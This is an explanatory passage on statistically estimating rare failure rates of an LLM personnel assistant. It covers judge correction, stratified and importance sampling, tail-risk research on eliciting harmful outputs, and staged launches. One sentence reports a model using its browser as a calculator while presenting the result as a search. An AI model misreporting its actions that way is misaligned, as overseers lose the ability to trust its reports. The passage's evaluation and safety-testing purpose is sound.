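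That advantage disappears if the judge's rates change from one set of answers to another. Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows how large the error can be when a team compares two models but has human marks for only one. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. When Rogan-Gladen was calibrated on Qwen's answers, its estimate for one of the study's two judges put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. Both judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. PPI++, which used human marks for both models, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points.

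The personnel team could make the same mistake when comparing two versions of its assistant. Suppose a new version halves the failure rate to 0.5%, but its longer answers raise the judge's false-alarm rate from 3% to 4%. The judge then flags 4.4% of the answers. Correcting that figure with the old error rates gives an estimated failure rate of 1.8%, so the team would wrongly reject the new version.

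Fiedler recommends measuring Youden's J, the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, for each model and distrusting the results when J is low or differs between models. The warning is useful, but a high J isn't enough when failures are rare. The pilot's judge has a J of 0.77, higher than any in Fiedler's study, but its correction is still too imprecise to use. J weights the two error rates equally, but at a 1% failure rate nearly all the uncertainty comes from false alarms.

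Fiedler also proves that PPI++ becomes Rogan-Gladen when it reuses one model's calibration marks for another. So the choice of method depends mostly on where the human marks come from. If they are a random sample of the answers under evaluation, the team should use PPI++. If the team has deliberately added bad answers, it needs Rogan-Gladen and a reason to believe that the judge treats those answers like the ones in the pilot. Collecting more marks doesn't provide that reason. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports an interval of −14.6 to +19.7 points for its corrected comparison, and notes that a larger calibration sample would have narrowed the interval but still required the assumption that the judge behaved the same way on both sets of answers.

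In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) compromise by estimating the failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, while keeping the error rates within ranges that the human marks make plausible. This lowered the average squared error by up to 9%, or up to 30% when they also grouped answers by the judge's confidence. Those gains are much too small to make the pilot's correction usable.

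### A gate that flagged nothing

All these corrections start from the flagged share, so they work only if the judge's flags are counted. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a system where the flags weren't counted. The system is an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand in conversations of several turns. An automatic release gate passes or fails each conversation. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the gate failed none, but people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 separate defects.

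The gate never used the judge's scores, so this result doesn't show that the judge missed all 23. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, returned nothing or broke a fixed rule. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but all 220 passed. In an earlier set, the gate failed 121 conversations, all because the agent had stopped responding.

The judge's scoring sheet made things worse because it had only three headings, for customer intent, brand voice and personalization. Of the 125 notes, 114 described trouble with the shopping cart or confirming an order. The judge filed 113 of those under brand voice, so these faults appeared in the scores as problems with tone.

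Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often detects the defects but the system discards its findings. They are right about the design, but connecting the judge to the gate might not have been enough. The judge wrote notes on 57% of the conversations, while two people who independently read a sample of 80 found defects in 15 and 9 of them. If the samples are comparable, many of the notes were false alarms. The automatic checks also missed seven of the nine recurring faults that people identified in an overlapping batch. The missed faults tended to depend on several turns, such as an order confirmation that referred to a proposal made three messages earlier.

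The study covers one product, and its test conversations include many difficult situations by design, so its percentages won't apply to a personnel assistant. However, the wiring fault could occur in any system.

No correction can fix a result like this. When no answers are flagged, the numerator of the Rogan-Gladen formula is zero minus the false-alarm rate, so the corrected failure rate can't be above zero, however many answers are bad. If the gate ignores answer quality altogether, its catch rate and false-alarm rate are both zero, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

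A result of zero failures is informative if the team knows that the gate works. A judge that catches 80% of bad answers would almost certainly flag some of the pilot's 100 bad answers. The personnel team should therefore put 20 known false promises through the whole system before it trusts a clean result. About 16 should be reported as failures, and if none are, some part of the system is not connected.

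### Checking every flag and a sample of the rest

In the pilot, the judge is most useful for deciding which answers people read. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) used this approach to search police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy. It warns that when cases are as rare as one in a thousand, even a slightly imperfect classifier produces more false positives than there are true cases, and the corrected count becomes meaningless. People therefore checked every report that the final stage of the search marked as positive or borderline.

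The personnel team can do the same in five steps:

1. Choose the judge and its instructions on separate answers, then leave them unchanged.
2. Run the judge on all 10,000 pilot answers.
3. Mix the 377 flagged answers with 300 drawn at random from the other 9,623, and hide the judge's verdicts.
4. Have the specialists mark all 677.
5. Count the bad answers among the flagged ones. Multiply the number found in the random sample by 9,623 ÷ 300, or about 32, and add the two figures.

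Hiding the judge's verdicts matters because people tend to agree with a verdict they can see. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form displayed them. Re-examining only the answers where the person and the judge disagree has a similar effect, since nobody rechecks the answers that both graded wrongly.

The marking takes 34 hours. The specialists find 80 false promises among the flagged answers, one for every 14 minutes of reading. In a random sample, they would find one about every five hours. They exclude the 297 false alarms from the count, so uncertainty about the false-alarm rate no longer affects the estimate. The estimate is about as precise as one from marking 1,400 random answers, which would take 70 hours. With 1,000 human marks, the standard error would be 0.20 points, lower than for any method in the earlier table.

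This method can easily overlook the 20 bad answers that the judge missed. They are among 9,623 unflagged answers, and a random check of 300 of those answers has a 53% chance of finding none of the 20.

| Bad answers found in the 300 | Chance | Estimated failure rate | Estimated catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 0.8% | 100% |
| 1 | 34% | 1.1% | 71% |
| 2 | 10% | 1.4% | 56% |

The estimate is right on average, but no single result gives the true 1%. The most likely result is to find no bad answers among the 300 unflagged ones checked, which puts the failure rate at 0.8% and suggests that the judge catches every bad answer. A team that stopped there would believe it had met its target. The upper bound guards against this mistake. At 95% confidence, the unflagged answers could still include up to 94 bad ones. With the 80 already found, that makes 174, or 1.7% of the pilot.

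If the specialists marked the answers correctly, the team knows that at least 80 of the 10,000 were bad, but not how many more were. To have a 95% chance of finding even one of the 20 bad answers that were missed, the specialists would have to mark about 1,340 unflagged answers, which would take 67 hours.

It may take less work to have the judge flag more answers. Since people now remove the false alarms, a high false-alarm rate adds checking time but doesn't distort the result, whereas the bad answers the judge misses end up in the large unflagged group, which people rarely read. Suppose a broader instruction raises the catch rate to 95% and the false-alarm rate to 10%. The judge then flags 1,085 answers, which take 54 hours to check instead of 19, and leaves 5 bad answers unflagged instead of 20. The same change would make the Rogan-Gladen correction less precise, so the team should decide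 how it will use the judge before tuning it.

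## Sampling where failures are likely

In its pilot, the personnel team checked every answer the judge flagged and only about one in 32 of the others. This gave a better estimate than checking the same number of answers at random. A team without a judge can get a similar benefit if it has some idea which questions the assistant gets wrong. It can test more of those questions and then correct the estimate for oversampling them.

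### Finding failures and estimating their rate

Suppose a specialist spends two days trying to make the assistant promise things it shouldn't, asking 150 awkward questions and following up any answer that looks shaky, and gets 30 false promises. The engineers can learn from all 30. But this doesn't mean the assistant's failure rate is 20%, because nobody knows how likely employees are to ask those questions. The Markup's tests of New York's chatbot had the same limitation.

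Testers call this deliberate search red-teaming. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that red-teaming can also produce a failure rate, but only if the testers can calculate how much more likely the search was to pick each input than ordinary use would have been. They can do this when software draws the questions at random, because the team sets the probabilities, but not when a specialist follows a hunch.

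For example, the software might sample each question about parental leave in the pilot's log with probability 1/2, and every other question with probability 1/20. Each bad answer in the sample then counts as 2 if it is about parental leave and as 20 otherwise. The sum is an unbiased estimate of the number of bad answers in the whole log.

The personnel team needs both kinds of work but should keep the results separate. The specialist's 30 questions go to the developers and then into the regression set, but they don't count towards the failure rate.

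### Stratified sampling

In stratified sampling, the team divides the traffic into groups, called strata, and decides how many questions to test from each. Parental leave questions, one such group in the earlier example, made up 5% of the traffic and got bad answers 12% of the time. Suppose that questions about other benefits with a condition attached, such as a minimum length of service, make up another 5% and get bad answers 4% of the time. Together, these "conditional benefits" questions are 10% of the traffic and get bad answers 8% of the time. The other 90% get bad answers 0.2% of the time.

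The overall rate is still 0.98%, or 0.10 × 8% + 0.90 × 0.2%.

The standard error depends on how the team divides its tests. For each group, the team calculates

share² × failure rate × (1 − failure rate) ÷ number of tests

then adds the results and takes the square root. The standard error is smallest when the number of tests in each group is proportional to share × √(failure rate × (1 − failure rate)). This is 0.0271 for conditional benefits and 0.0402 for everything else, so out of 1,000 tests, about 403 should go to conditional benefits and 597 to the rest.

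| How the team divides 1,000 tests | Conditional benefits | Everything else | Standard error | Worth this many random tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | about 100 | about 900 | 0.31 points | 1,000 |
| By share of traffic | 100 | 900 | 0.30 points | 1,060 |
| Optimally | 403 | 597 | 0.21 points | 2,140 |
| Evenly | 500 | 500 | 0.22 points | 2,060 |
| By share of bad answers | 816 | 184 | 0.31 points | 1,000 |

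The optimal division is as useful as 1,140 extra random tests, which would take the specialists 57 hours to mark. An even split is almost as useful, and it doesn't require the failure rates, which the team won't know beforehand.

Allocating tests in proportion to bad answers, as in the last row, loses the whole gain. Conditional benefits account for 82% of the bad answers, but giving them 82% of the tests leaves only 184 tests for the other 90% of the traffic.

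The team may also be wrong about which questions are risky. If both groups really fail 0.98% of the time, the 403–597 split gives a standard error of 0.37 points, slightly worse than random sampling. A wrong guess about risk makes the estimate less precise, but it is still right on average.

Reweighting the results is essential. Suppose the specialists find 32 bad answers among the 403 and 1 among the 597. The raw rate, 33 in 1,000, would give an estimate of 660 false promises a month. The reweighted rate is 0.10 × 32/403 + 0.90 × 1/597, or 0.94%, which is about 189 a month.

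The gain applies to the estimate and may not carry over to an upper bound. The 597 answers have a 30% chance of containing no bad ones, in which case the standard error formula implies a failure rate of exactly zero for the 90% of traffic they came from. An exact bound would allow a rate of up to 0.5% in that group, or 90 false promises a month.

With 32 bad answers in one group and 1 in the other, a cautious method is to calculate an exact 97.5% upper bound for each group, multiply each bound by that group's share of traffic and add the results, which gives 1.9%. A random sample of 1,000 answers with 10 bad ones would give an upper bound of 1.7%, so the stratified test does slightly worse by this method. A team that mainly wants a low upper bound should therefore put more of its tests into the large, apparently safe group.

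### When the traffic shares are wrong

A wrong traffic share is worse than a wrong guess about risk because it biases the estimate. The table shows the true failure rate if the team assumes that conditional benefits make up 10% of traffic but the real share differs.

| Real share of conditional benefits | Rate the test reports, on average | True rate | False promises a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.98% | 0.59% | 118 |
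| 10% | 0.98% | 0.98% | 196 |
| 15% | 0.98% | 1.37% | 274 |
| 20% | 0.98% | 1.76% | 352 |

Nothing in the marks reveals the error. If the real share is 20%, marking more answers only narrows the interval around the wrong figure.

The share is also uncertain, and each percentage point of error in it moves the overall failure rate by 0.078 points. If the team estimates the 10% share from a survey of 100 questions, the share has a standard error of 3 points, which adds 0.23 points of uncertainty to that rate. Combined with the 0.21 points from marking, the total is 0.32 points, which cancels everything the team gained by stratifying.

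A log of real questions solves most of this problem. Software can sort the pilot's 10,000 questions by subject in minutes, and a share based on that many questions has a standard error of only 0.3 percentage points. The team must sort questions the same way for the shares and for the sample, but the sorting can be imperfect. If the software puts some parental-leave questions in the wrong group, the groups differ less in risk and the team gains less precision, but the estimate stays unbiased. If the software sorts the sample but the shares come from a specialist's reading of old tickets, the shares may not match the groups in the sample.

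Separate rates for each group are also useful when the traffic changes, as it did after the new leave scheme in the earlier example. The team can recalculate the overall rate without marking more answers, provided the questions within each group stay much the same. A new scheme may bring new kinds of question, so the team should mark a fresh sample from the affected group when it can.

### Importance sampling

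Importance sampling extends the idea from groups to single questions. The team can give every question its own chance of selection, for example a higher one when the search found only a poor match for it. Each bad answer then counts in proportion to how common the question is in traffic compared with the test:

estimated failure rate = (1 ÷ n) × sum of f(x) × p(x) ÷ q(x)

Here n is the number of tests, x is the question drawn in each one, and f(x) is 1 if the answer is bad and 0 if it is acceptable. The chance of drawing x is p(x) from traffic and q(x) in the test.

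The same formula works for the stratified example. Questions about conditional benefits make up 10% of the traffic and 40.3% of the tests, so each bad answer about them counts as 0.10 ÷ 0.403, or about 0.248. Each bad answer about anything else counts as 0.90 ÷ 0.597, or about 1.508. The 32 bad answers about conditional benefits and the one about anything else add up to about 9.4, and dividing by the 1,000 tests gives the same 0.94%.

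The formula requires p(x), which nobody knows for questions that employees haven't asked yet. In a log of 10,000 questions, p(x) is 1 in 10,000 for each question, and the result is an estimate for that log.

### How a poor sampling distribution hides failures

The estimate is unbiased only if every question that can fail has some chance of being selected, and the night shift's questions in the earlier example had none.

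A very small chance of selection is almost as bad. Suppose the team, convinced that conditional benefits are the problem, gives them 980 of the 1,000 tests and leaves 20 for everything else. There is a 96% chance that none of those 20 answers is bad. The estimated failure rate is then about 0.8%, with an apparent standard error of only 0.09 percentage points. In most of the remaining cases, one of the 20 answers is bad. That answer represents 4.5% of the traffic, so the estimate jumps to about 5.3%.

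The results are right on average, but a team that runs the test once will probably get a result that is too low. The real standard error is 0.90 points, ten times the estimate from the data and three times the standard error of a random sample.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) report that when small models produce an output very rarely, importance sampling often finds no input that triggers it and so estimates its probability as zero. A competing method avoids zeros but tends to overestimate. They argue that the choice should depend on whether it is worse to underestimate and miss real failures, or to overestimate and send people to investigate false alarms. A personnel department worried about false promises would probably prefer the method that overestimates.

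The usual protection is defensive sampling, which draws a fixed part of the test from ordinary traffic. The personnel team could draw 300 questions at random from its log and 700 from those about conditional benefits. No bad answer can then count for more than 3.3 times what it would in a purely random sample. The standard error is 0.26 points, slightly larger than with the optimal division but smaller than with random sampling. The 300 random questions also give the team a chance of finding faults where it had no reason to look.

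In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) spread the risk in another way, by sampling from several distributions, skewed to different degrees towards the output they were looking for, and combining the results. They used this method to study how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is hard to read.

### Failures that cluster on a few inputs

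All these methods work best when failures are concentrated. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, found that failures often are, at least in arithmetic. The researchers took nine word problems from a set of school mathematics questions and turned each into a template with blanks for names and numbers, which gave about 100,000 versions of each problem. Three language models answered each version several times, and the researchers took each model's majority answer.

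In three cases, a single value in one blank accounted for more than 80% of the failures:

- OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had to work out how many golf balls were blue. When the fraction was 2/7, one of 31 possible fractions, it often got the multiplication wrong, and 82% of its failures on that template involved that fraction.
- Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math had to divide a total between teaspoons of sugar and cups of water. When the ratio included exactly one cup of water, it tended to convert cups into teaspoons, which the problem didn't call for. This value accounted for 86% of its failures.
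- Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had to calculate a fruit harvest, and 81% of its failures came when the field measured 35 units.

The clustering was weaker elsewhere. Kim and colleagues measured it on a scale where 0 means failures are spread evenly over a blank's possible values. By their own reported scores, only 6 of 17 model-template pairs reach 0.9 on their most uneven blank, though they write that most do. The lowest score is 0.21.

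To exploit the clusters, the researchers had software learn where to sample. It first drew every value equally often, then after each of ten rounds raised the chance of drawing values that had appeared in failures. The software mixed the resulting distribution with ordinary sampling as a safeguard and used the importance-sampling formula to estimate the failure rate.

For Gemini on the fruit template, this method needed 156 times fewer model calls than sampling evenly to reach an equally narrow interval. The reduction was at most about 17 times for any other pair of model and template, and the median was 4.6 times with the same defensive setting and the largest number of votes. Nine of the 27 pairs had too few failures to study, because the method learns from failures and needs some to start with.

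The gain of 156 also depended on the number of votes. With 4 votes per question instead of 16, the gain for the same model and template was only 1.06. More votes remove occasional errors and leave the ones a model makes nearly every time, which are easier to target. Kim and colleagues warn that the method may work less well when a model answers only once, as a personnel assistant does.

The researchers' ideal is to draw each question in proportion to the failures it causes. This is the best choice if each question either always fails or never does. If questions fail only some of the time, sampling this way can be the same mistake as giving 82% of the tests to conditional benefits.

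A program can also check the answers to arithmetic templates, and the researchers knew exactly how likely each question was because they had invented the whole population. Neither is true of a personnel assistant. Even in their smallest setting, the researchers used 5,000 questions to learn where to sample. The specialists would need 250 hours to mark that many answers at three minutes each.

The personnel team can still use templates to find faults. One might read, "I've worked here for [number] months on a [type of] contract in [country]. Can I take [benefit]?" With 24 lengths of service, 3 contracts, 4 countries and 5 benefits, this template produces 1,440 questions. The policies determine the right answer to each, so a simple program can flag many of the system's wrong answers. If the failures cluster at exactly twelve months, the engineers have something specific to repair. The share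 of the 1,440 questions that the system gets wrong is not its failure rate on real traffic, because employees' circumstances are not spread evenly across the combinations.

### Methods for much rarer outputs

Some research methods target outputs with probabilities as low as one in a billion. Despite their names and claims, they don't estimate what the personnel team needs to measure, and most need access that the provider of a hosted model doesn't give. A team using a hosted model can send and receive text, but it usually can't see the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) or its internal calculations.

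Wu and Hilton estimate how often inputs from an exactly defined distribution make a model choose one particular token, or piece of a word, as the next one. The inputs were random strings, such as jumbled Spanish words or fragments of code, and the models were tiny, with one to four layers. The target outputs had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton measured these probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 model calls, too few for random sampling to produce many of the target outputs.

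The researchers tried importance sampling and extrapolation. Importance sampling used the model's gradients, which measure how its output responds to small changes in the input, to steer towards inputs that trigger the token. Extrapolation fitted a statistical distribution to the model's internal values and used it to estimate the rare cases. Importance sampling did better. Estimates of zero were common, so the researchers adjusted the results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu rightly object that nobody would have those probabilities in practice.

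Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed question. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely next token. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

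Drawing 10,000 answers to every question takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues instead draw answers from a related model that misbehaves more often, and weight each one by how likely the original model was to write it. This matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It also worked for invented facts and for flattery, which are closer to a personnel assistant's faults. The method requires the model's weights, so it can't be used on a hosted model. Pernice and Aranguri report a saving of up to 30 times on one small model with a related method, but it can't be used on a hosted model either, because it needs token-by-token scores from two models.

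A failure rate estimated for one wording of a question may not hold for another. When Angell and colleagues had a model reword each request 25 times, with no intent to trick the system, the chance of a harmful answer sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude. A low estimated failure rate for "Can I take paid parental leave now?" may therefore be a poor guide to the rate for "baby due in march, which form do I send in to get my paid leave?"

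Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, also keep the prompt fixed but use only the original model. Their software starts many answers at once and pauses them at intervals to copy partial answers from groups that seem more likely to end in the rare output and drop some from crowded, ordinary groups. It then adjusts the answers' weights so that each group still represents the same share of the model's possible answers.

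The estimate is right on average however the software forms the groups, but its precision depends on the grouping. In a test on a small story-writing model, the target output occurred about once in 80,000 answers. The best settings, which used the model's internal values to form the early groups, were about twice as efficient as plain sampling. Grouping by an automatic score of the unfinished text was less than half as efficient as plain sampling. Grouping by score doesn't require access to the model's internals, so a team could try it on a hosted model if the service can resume unfinished answers, but this result gives little reason to do so.

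Liu and colleagues also tested what happens when someone widens the definition of a failure after sampling. Two methods that had targeted the original definition underestimated the new failure rate by about 60%, because they had rarely produced the newly included outputs. The best versions of weighted ensemble sampling were within about 2%. The personnel team's definition of a failure will also change as its specialists' criteria drift. A stratified sample from its log would remain usable, because every question had a known chance of selection. However, the specialists would have to mark the answers again, and the old division of tests among the strata might no longer be efficient.

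| Method | What it estimates | Access it needs | Possible with a hosted model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Share of inputs from a defined distribution that produce one chosen token | Gradients or internal values | No |
| Angell and colleagues | Chance of a harmful answer to one question | Model weights | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Chance of a rare output for one prompt | Internal values for the best version | Only a weaker version, if the service can resume partial answers |
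| Kim and colleagues | Failure rate over all versions of a template | Answers only | Yes |

A team that runs its own open model could use more of these methods, but they would cover only part of a RAG system. The prompt includes the passages that the search returned, so a team that holds the prompt fixed measures how often the model misuses those passages but leaves out every search failure. In Leung and colleagues' human count, about three-quarters of the errors began before the model started writing.

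Simpler methods are enough for a fault that occurs once in a hundred answers. The team can run a suspect question through the whole assistant, including search, 300 times. If the assistant fails on that question 1% of the time, there is a 95% chance that at least one of those answers will be bad.

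## Setting a release limit and measuring after launch

So far the personnel department's limit of 1 bad answer in 100 has been a round number. The department can instead derive a limit from the number of questions it expects and the harm a false promise would cause.

### What a false promise costs

At 20,000 questions a month, a 1% failure rate means 200 false promises. The severity levels in the marking rules help to estimate their cost. The costs below are invented and take into account that some employees check an answer before acting on it.

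| Severity | False promises a month | Average cost of each | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | £3,000 | £30,000 |
| Medium | 40 | £200 | £8,000 |
| Low | 150 | £10 | £1,500 |
| Total | 200 | about £200 | £39,500 |

The assistant also saves money. If a specialist's reply costs £5 in staff time, and two in five of these questions would otherwise have reached a specialist, each answer saves £2 on average.

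break-even failure rate = saving per answer ÷ average cost of a bad answer = £2 ÷ £200 = 1%

At 1%, the harm cancels the savings, so this is the highest limit the department could defend. It has reason to set a lower one, because the employer keeps the savings while employees bear most of the losses unless the employer compensates them.

The ten high-severity answers cause three-quarters of the cost, so the department might want a separate limit for them, such as two a month, or 1 in 10,000. To show that the assistant meets that limit, the department would have to mark about 30,000 answers, which would take about 1,500 hours, and find no high-severity ones. It is more practical to stop the assistant from answering the questions that lead to them.

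The same calculation works for a single subject. In the earlier example, the assistant gets 1,000 questions a month about parental leave and answers 12% of them badly, compared with 0.4% of questions on everything else. Those 120 false promises cost about £24,000, while having specialists answer all 1,000 questions would cost £5,000. The assistant should therefore refer parental leave questions to the specialists until the engineers fix the fault.

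### A filter that also removes good answers

A filter checks each answer before the employee sees it, and sends the question to a specialist if the answer looks bad. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, uses one filter to block unsuitable questions and another to check the generated answer, according to the Government Digital Service.

The table shows the pilot's judge applied to a month's traffic, first with its original, narrow instruction (80% catch rate, 3% false-alarm rate) and then with the broader one (95% catch rate, 10% false-alarm rate).

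| Per month | No filter | Narrow filter | Broad filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| False promises blocked | 0 | 160 | 190 |
| Acceptable answers blocked | 0 | 594 | 1,980 |
| False promises delivered | 200 | 40 | 10 |
| Failure rate of delivered answers | 1.0% | 0.21% | 0.06% |
| Staff cost of blocked questions | £0 | £3,770 | £10,850 |
| Harm from delivered false promises | £40,000 | £8,000 | £2,000 |
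| Total cost | £40,000 | £11,770 | £12,850 |

The narrow filter is clearly worth having. Replacing it with the broad one would stop 30 more false promises but block 1,386 more acceptable answers, which would be worthwhile only if the average false promise costs more than about £236. The department estimates £200, but that figure is too rough to tell whether the true cost is above or below £236.

An assistant that declines every question has a failure rate of zero, so the team should always report the share of questions answered as well. For GOV.UK Chat, the Government Digital Service reports 90% accuracy and an answer rate of 88% for questions within its scope. Some people in the first GOV.UK Chat pilot got no answer because of how they phrased the question, so the developers had the assistant ask for clarification. Asking "Which office do you work in?" might also recover some of the 594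 acceptable answers.

A judge that filters the system's answers can't also measure how many bad ones it misses, because it has already passed every answer that employees see, so people have to mark a sample of those answers.

### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

As people ask the assistant more questions, the chance that it meets an exceptionally dangerous one rises, even though greater use does not by itself raise the failure rate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts how dangerous the worst question will be.

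They give each question an elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behavior. The forecast has four steps:

1. Estimate p for every question in the test, for example by sampling many answers to each.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least as high.
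4. Extend the line to a share of 1 in n, where n is the number of questions expected after launch.

Because the line is straight, −ln p for the worst question shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of questions. Suppose the worst question in 100 has a 0.1% chance of a bad answer and the worst in 1,000 has a 1% chance. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6, and forecasting from the line means assuming that it will fall by another third with each further tenfold increase.

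| Number of questions | −ln p | Worst question's chance of a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 3.1 | 4.6% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 2.0 | 13% (forecast) |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the results came within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% would count as a success if the true value were anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

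The method assumes that people will ask the same sort of questions after launch as in the test, and that the pattern among the ten highest scores continues beyond them. With only ten points, one unusual question can change the line's slope. Most of the experiments measured the chance of one fixed sentence, which takes little computation but misses answers that give the same instructions in other words. Angell and colleagues instead estimated the chance of any harmful answer. Using 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests, they forecast the worst risk among the rest fairly accurately.

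The department can't use any of this to judge whether the assistant meets a 1% limit, because the limit applies to the average failure rate. One question in 100,000 with a 13% chance of a bad answer hardly changes that average. The method suits events that should never happen, such as revealing a colleague's diagnosis. But sampling 100 answers to each of 900 questions produces 90,000 answers, far too many for the specialists to mark.

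In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast average rates of misbehavior by replaying real traffic. They took conversations from an earlier OpenAI model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. Their forecasts mostly fell within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time.

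Williams and colleagues' largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 involved a fault in which the model used its web browser as a calculator but presented the result as a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of their largest errors came from differences between the test set-up and the live system. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

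The personnel team can run last month's questions through each new version, using the live search index and settings. But if a forecast of 0.6% is off by even a factor of two, the real rate could be 1.2%, so the team still has to measure the rate after launch.

### A launch in stages

A staged launch gives a growing share of employees access to the assistant. At each stage, the specialists mark a random sample of its answers to employees' real questions.

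GOV.UK Chat grew this way. Users asked 23,838 questions in the web pilot, and reviewers scored 1,084 of the answers. In the app pilot, users asked 2,670 questions, and the team reviewed the answers to 1,338 of them. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that the assistant then opened to all users of the government's app on 26 March 2026, without publicity. Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* reports that the assistant handled more than 15,000 questions before its official launch in May, when the app had 563,000 registered users.

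The upper bound from each stage depends on how many answers people mark. If a fault had appeared in none of the 1,084 answers marked in the web pilot, its bound would be 0.28%, however many other answers the system gave. The bound also applies only to the people in that stage. Participants in the app pilot used a test version for iPhones, so their results may not hold for Android users.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends starting high-risk uses with a shadow deployment, in which the system runs alongside the existing process and nobody acts on its output. For the personnel team, specialists would answer employees' emails as usual while the assistant answered the same questions without employees seeing its replies, so a false promise would harm nobody.

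| Stage | Questions a month | Answers marked so far | Upper bound if none is bad | Bad answers that stop the launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | None answered for employees | 100 | 2.95% | 6 |
| 5% of employees | 1,000 | 400 | 0.75% | 11 |
| 25% of employees | 5,000 | 1,000 | 0.30% | 19 |

Before each expansion, the team multiplies the upper bound on the failure rate by the next stage's monthly traffic. After 100 answers with no false promises, the next stage could still produce about 30 false promises a month, which the department might accept for a few weeks. Once all employees use the assistant, the same bound would allow 590 a month, which the department could not accept.

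The team should choose the 5% at random, because volunteers or a single department may ask different questions from everyone else. The team should also pause the launch after even one high-severity false promise, whatever the overall count, until the engineers know the cause.

### Why repeated checks need a sequential rule

Weekly checks with an ordinary test would almost certainly stop a good assistant eventually. Suppose the specialists mark 300 answers a week and stop the launch if four or more are bad. An assistant with a failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has a 6.5% chance of being stopped in any one week, but a 97% chance of being stopped at least once over a year.

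A sequential rule accounts in advance for every time the team checks the results. The personnel team could keep two running scores that both start at 1 and change with every marked answer.

| | Passing score | Stopping score |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answer | Multiply by 1.0076 | Multiply by 0.9899 |
| Bad answer | Multiply by 0.25 | Multiply by 2 |
| Decision at 20 | Expand the launch | Stop the launch |

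Each score is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the results at one failure rate divided by their probability at another. The passing score compares a rate of 0.25% with the 1% limit, so each acceptable answer multiplies it by 0.9975 ÷ 0.99. The stopping score compares a rate of 2% with the same limit.

Even if the team checks the scores after every answer, the passing score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 when the true rate is 1% or more, and the stopping score has at most a 5% chance of doing so when the true rate is 1% or less. The last column of the previous table also uses the stopping score.

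Passing takes 397 clean answers instead of 299, and each bad answer adds about 185 more. Moving from 5% to 25% of employees therefore takes 400 marked answers if none is bad, or about 580 if one is. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.1% passes after about 490 answers on average. If the engineers change the assistant during the launch, both scores go back to 1.

Short trials are poor at detecting rare failures at this volume. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) advises releasing a change to 5–10% of traffic, watching it for 24 to 48 hours, and undoing it if results get worse. The personnel assistant receives about 670 questions a day, so such a trial would cover between 33 and 133 questions. That is enough to notice broken links, but a change that raised the rate of false promises to 2% would have a 51% chance of producing none in the smallest trial and a 7% chance in the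 largest.

After a long run of acceptable answers, the stopping score reacts slowly to a new fault. A thousand acceptable answers reduce it to 0.00004, so many bad answers must follow before it reaches 20. For permanent monitoring, the team can reset the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The score then reacts faster, but the 5% guarantee no longer holds and false alarms will eventually occur. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) argues for watching for changes, which can come from the questions, the model, the retrieval system or the rules for refusing.

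### How Pinterest measures rare violations

Pinterest, the image-sharing service, has measured rare failures daily for more than a year by estimating the share of each day's views that went to content breaking a given policy. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, a paper for the data-mining conference KDD.

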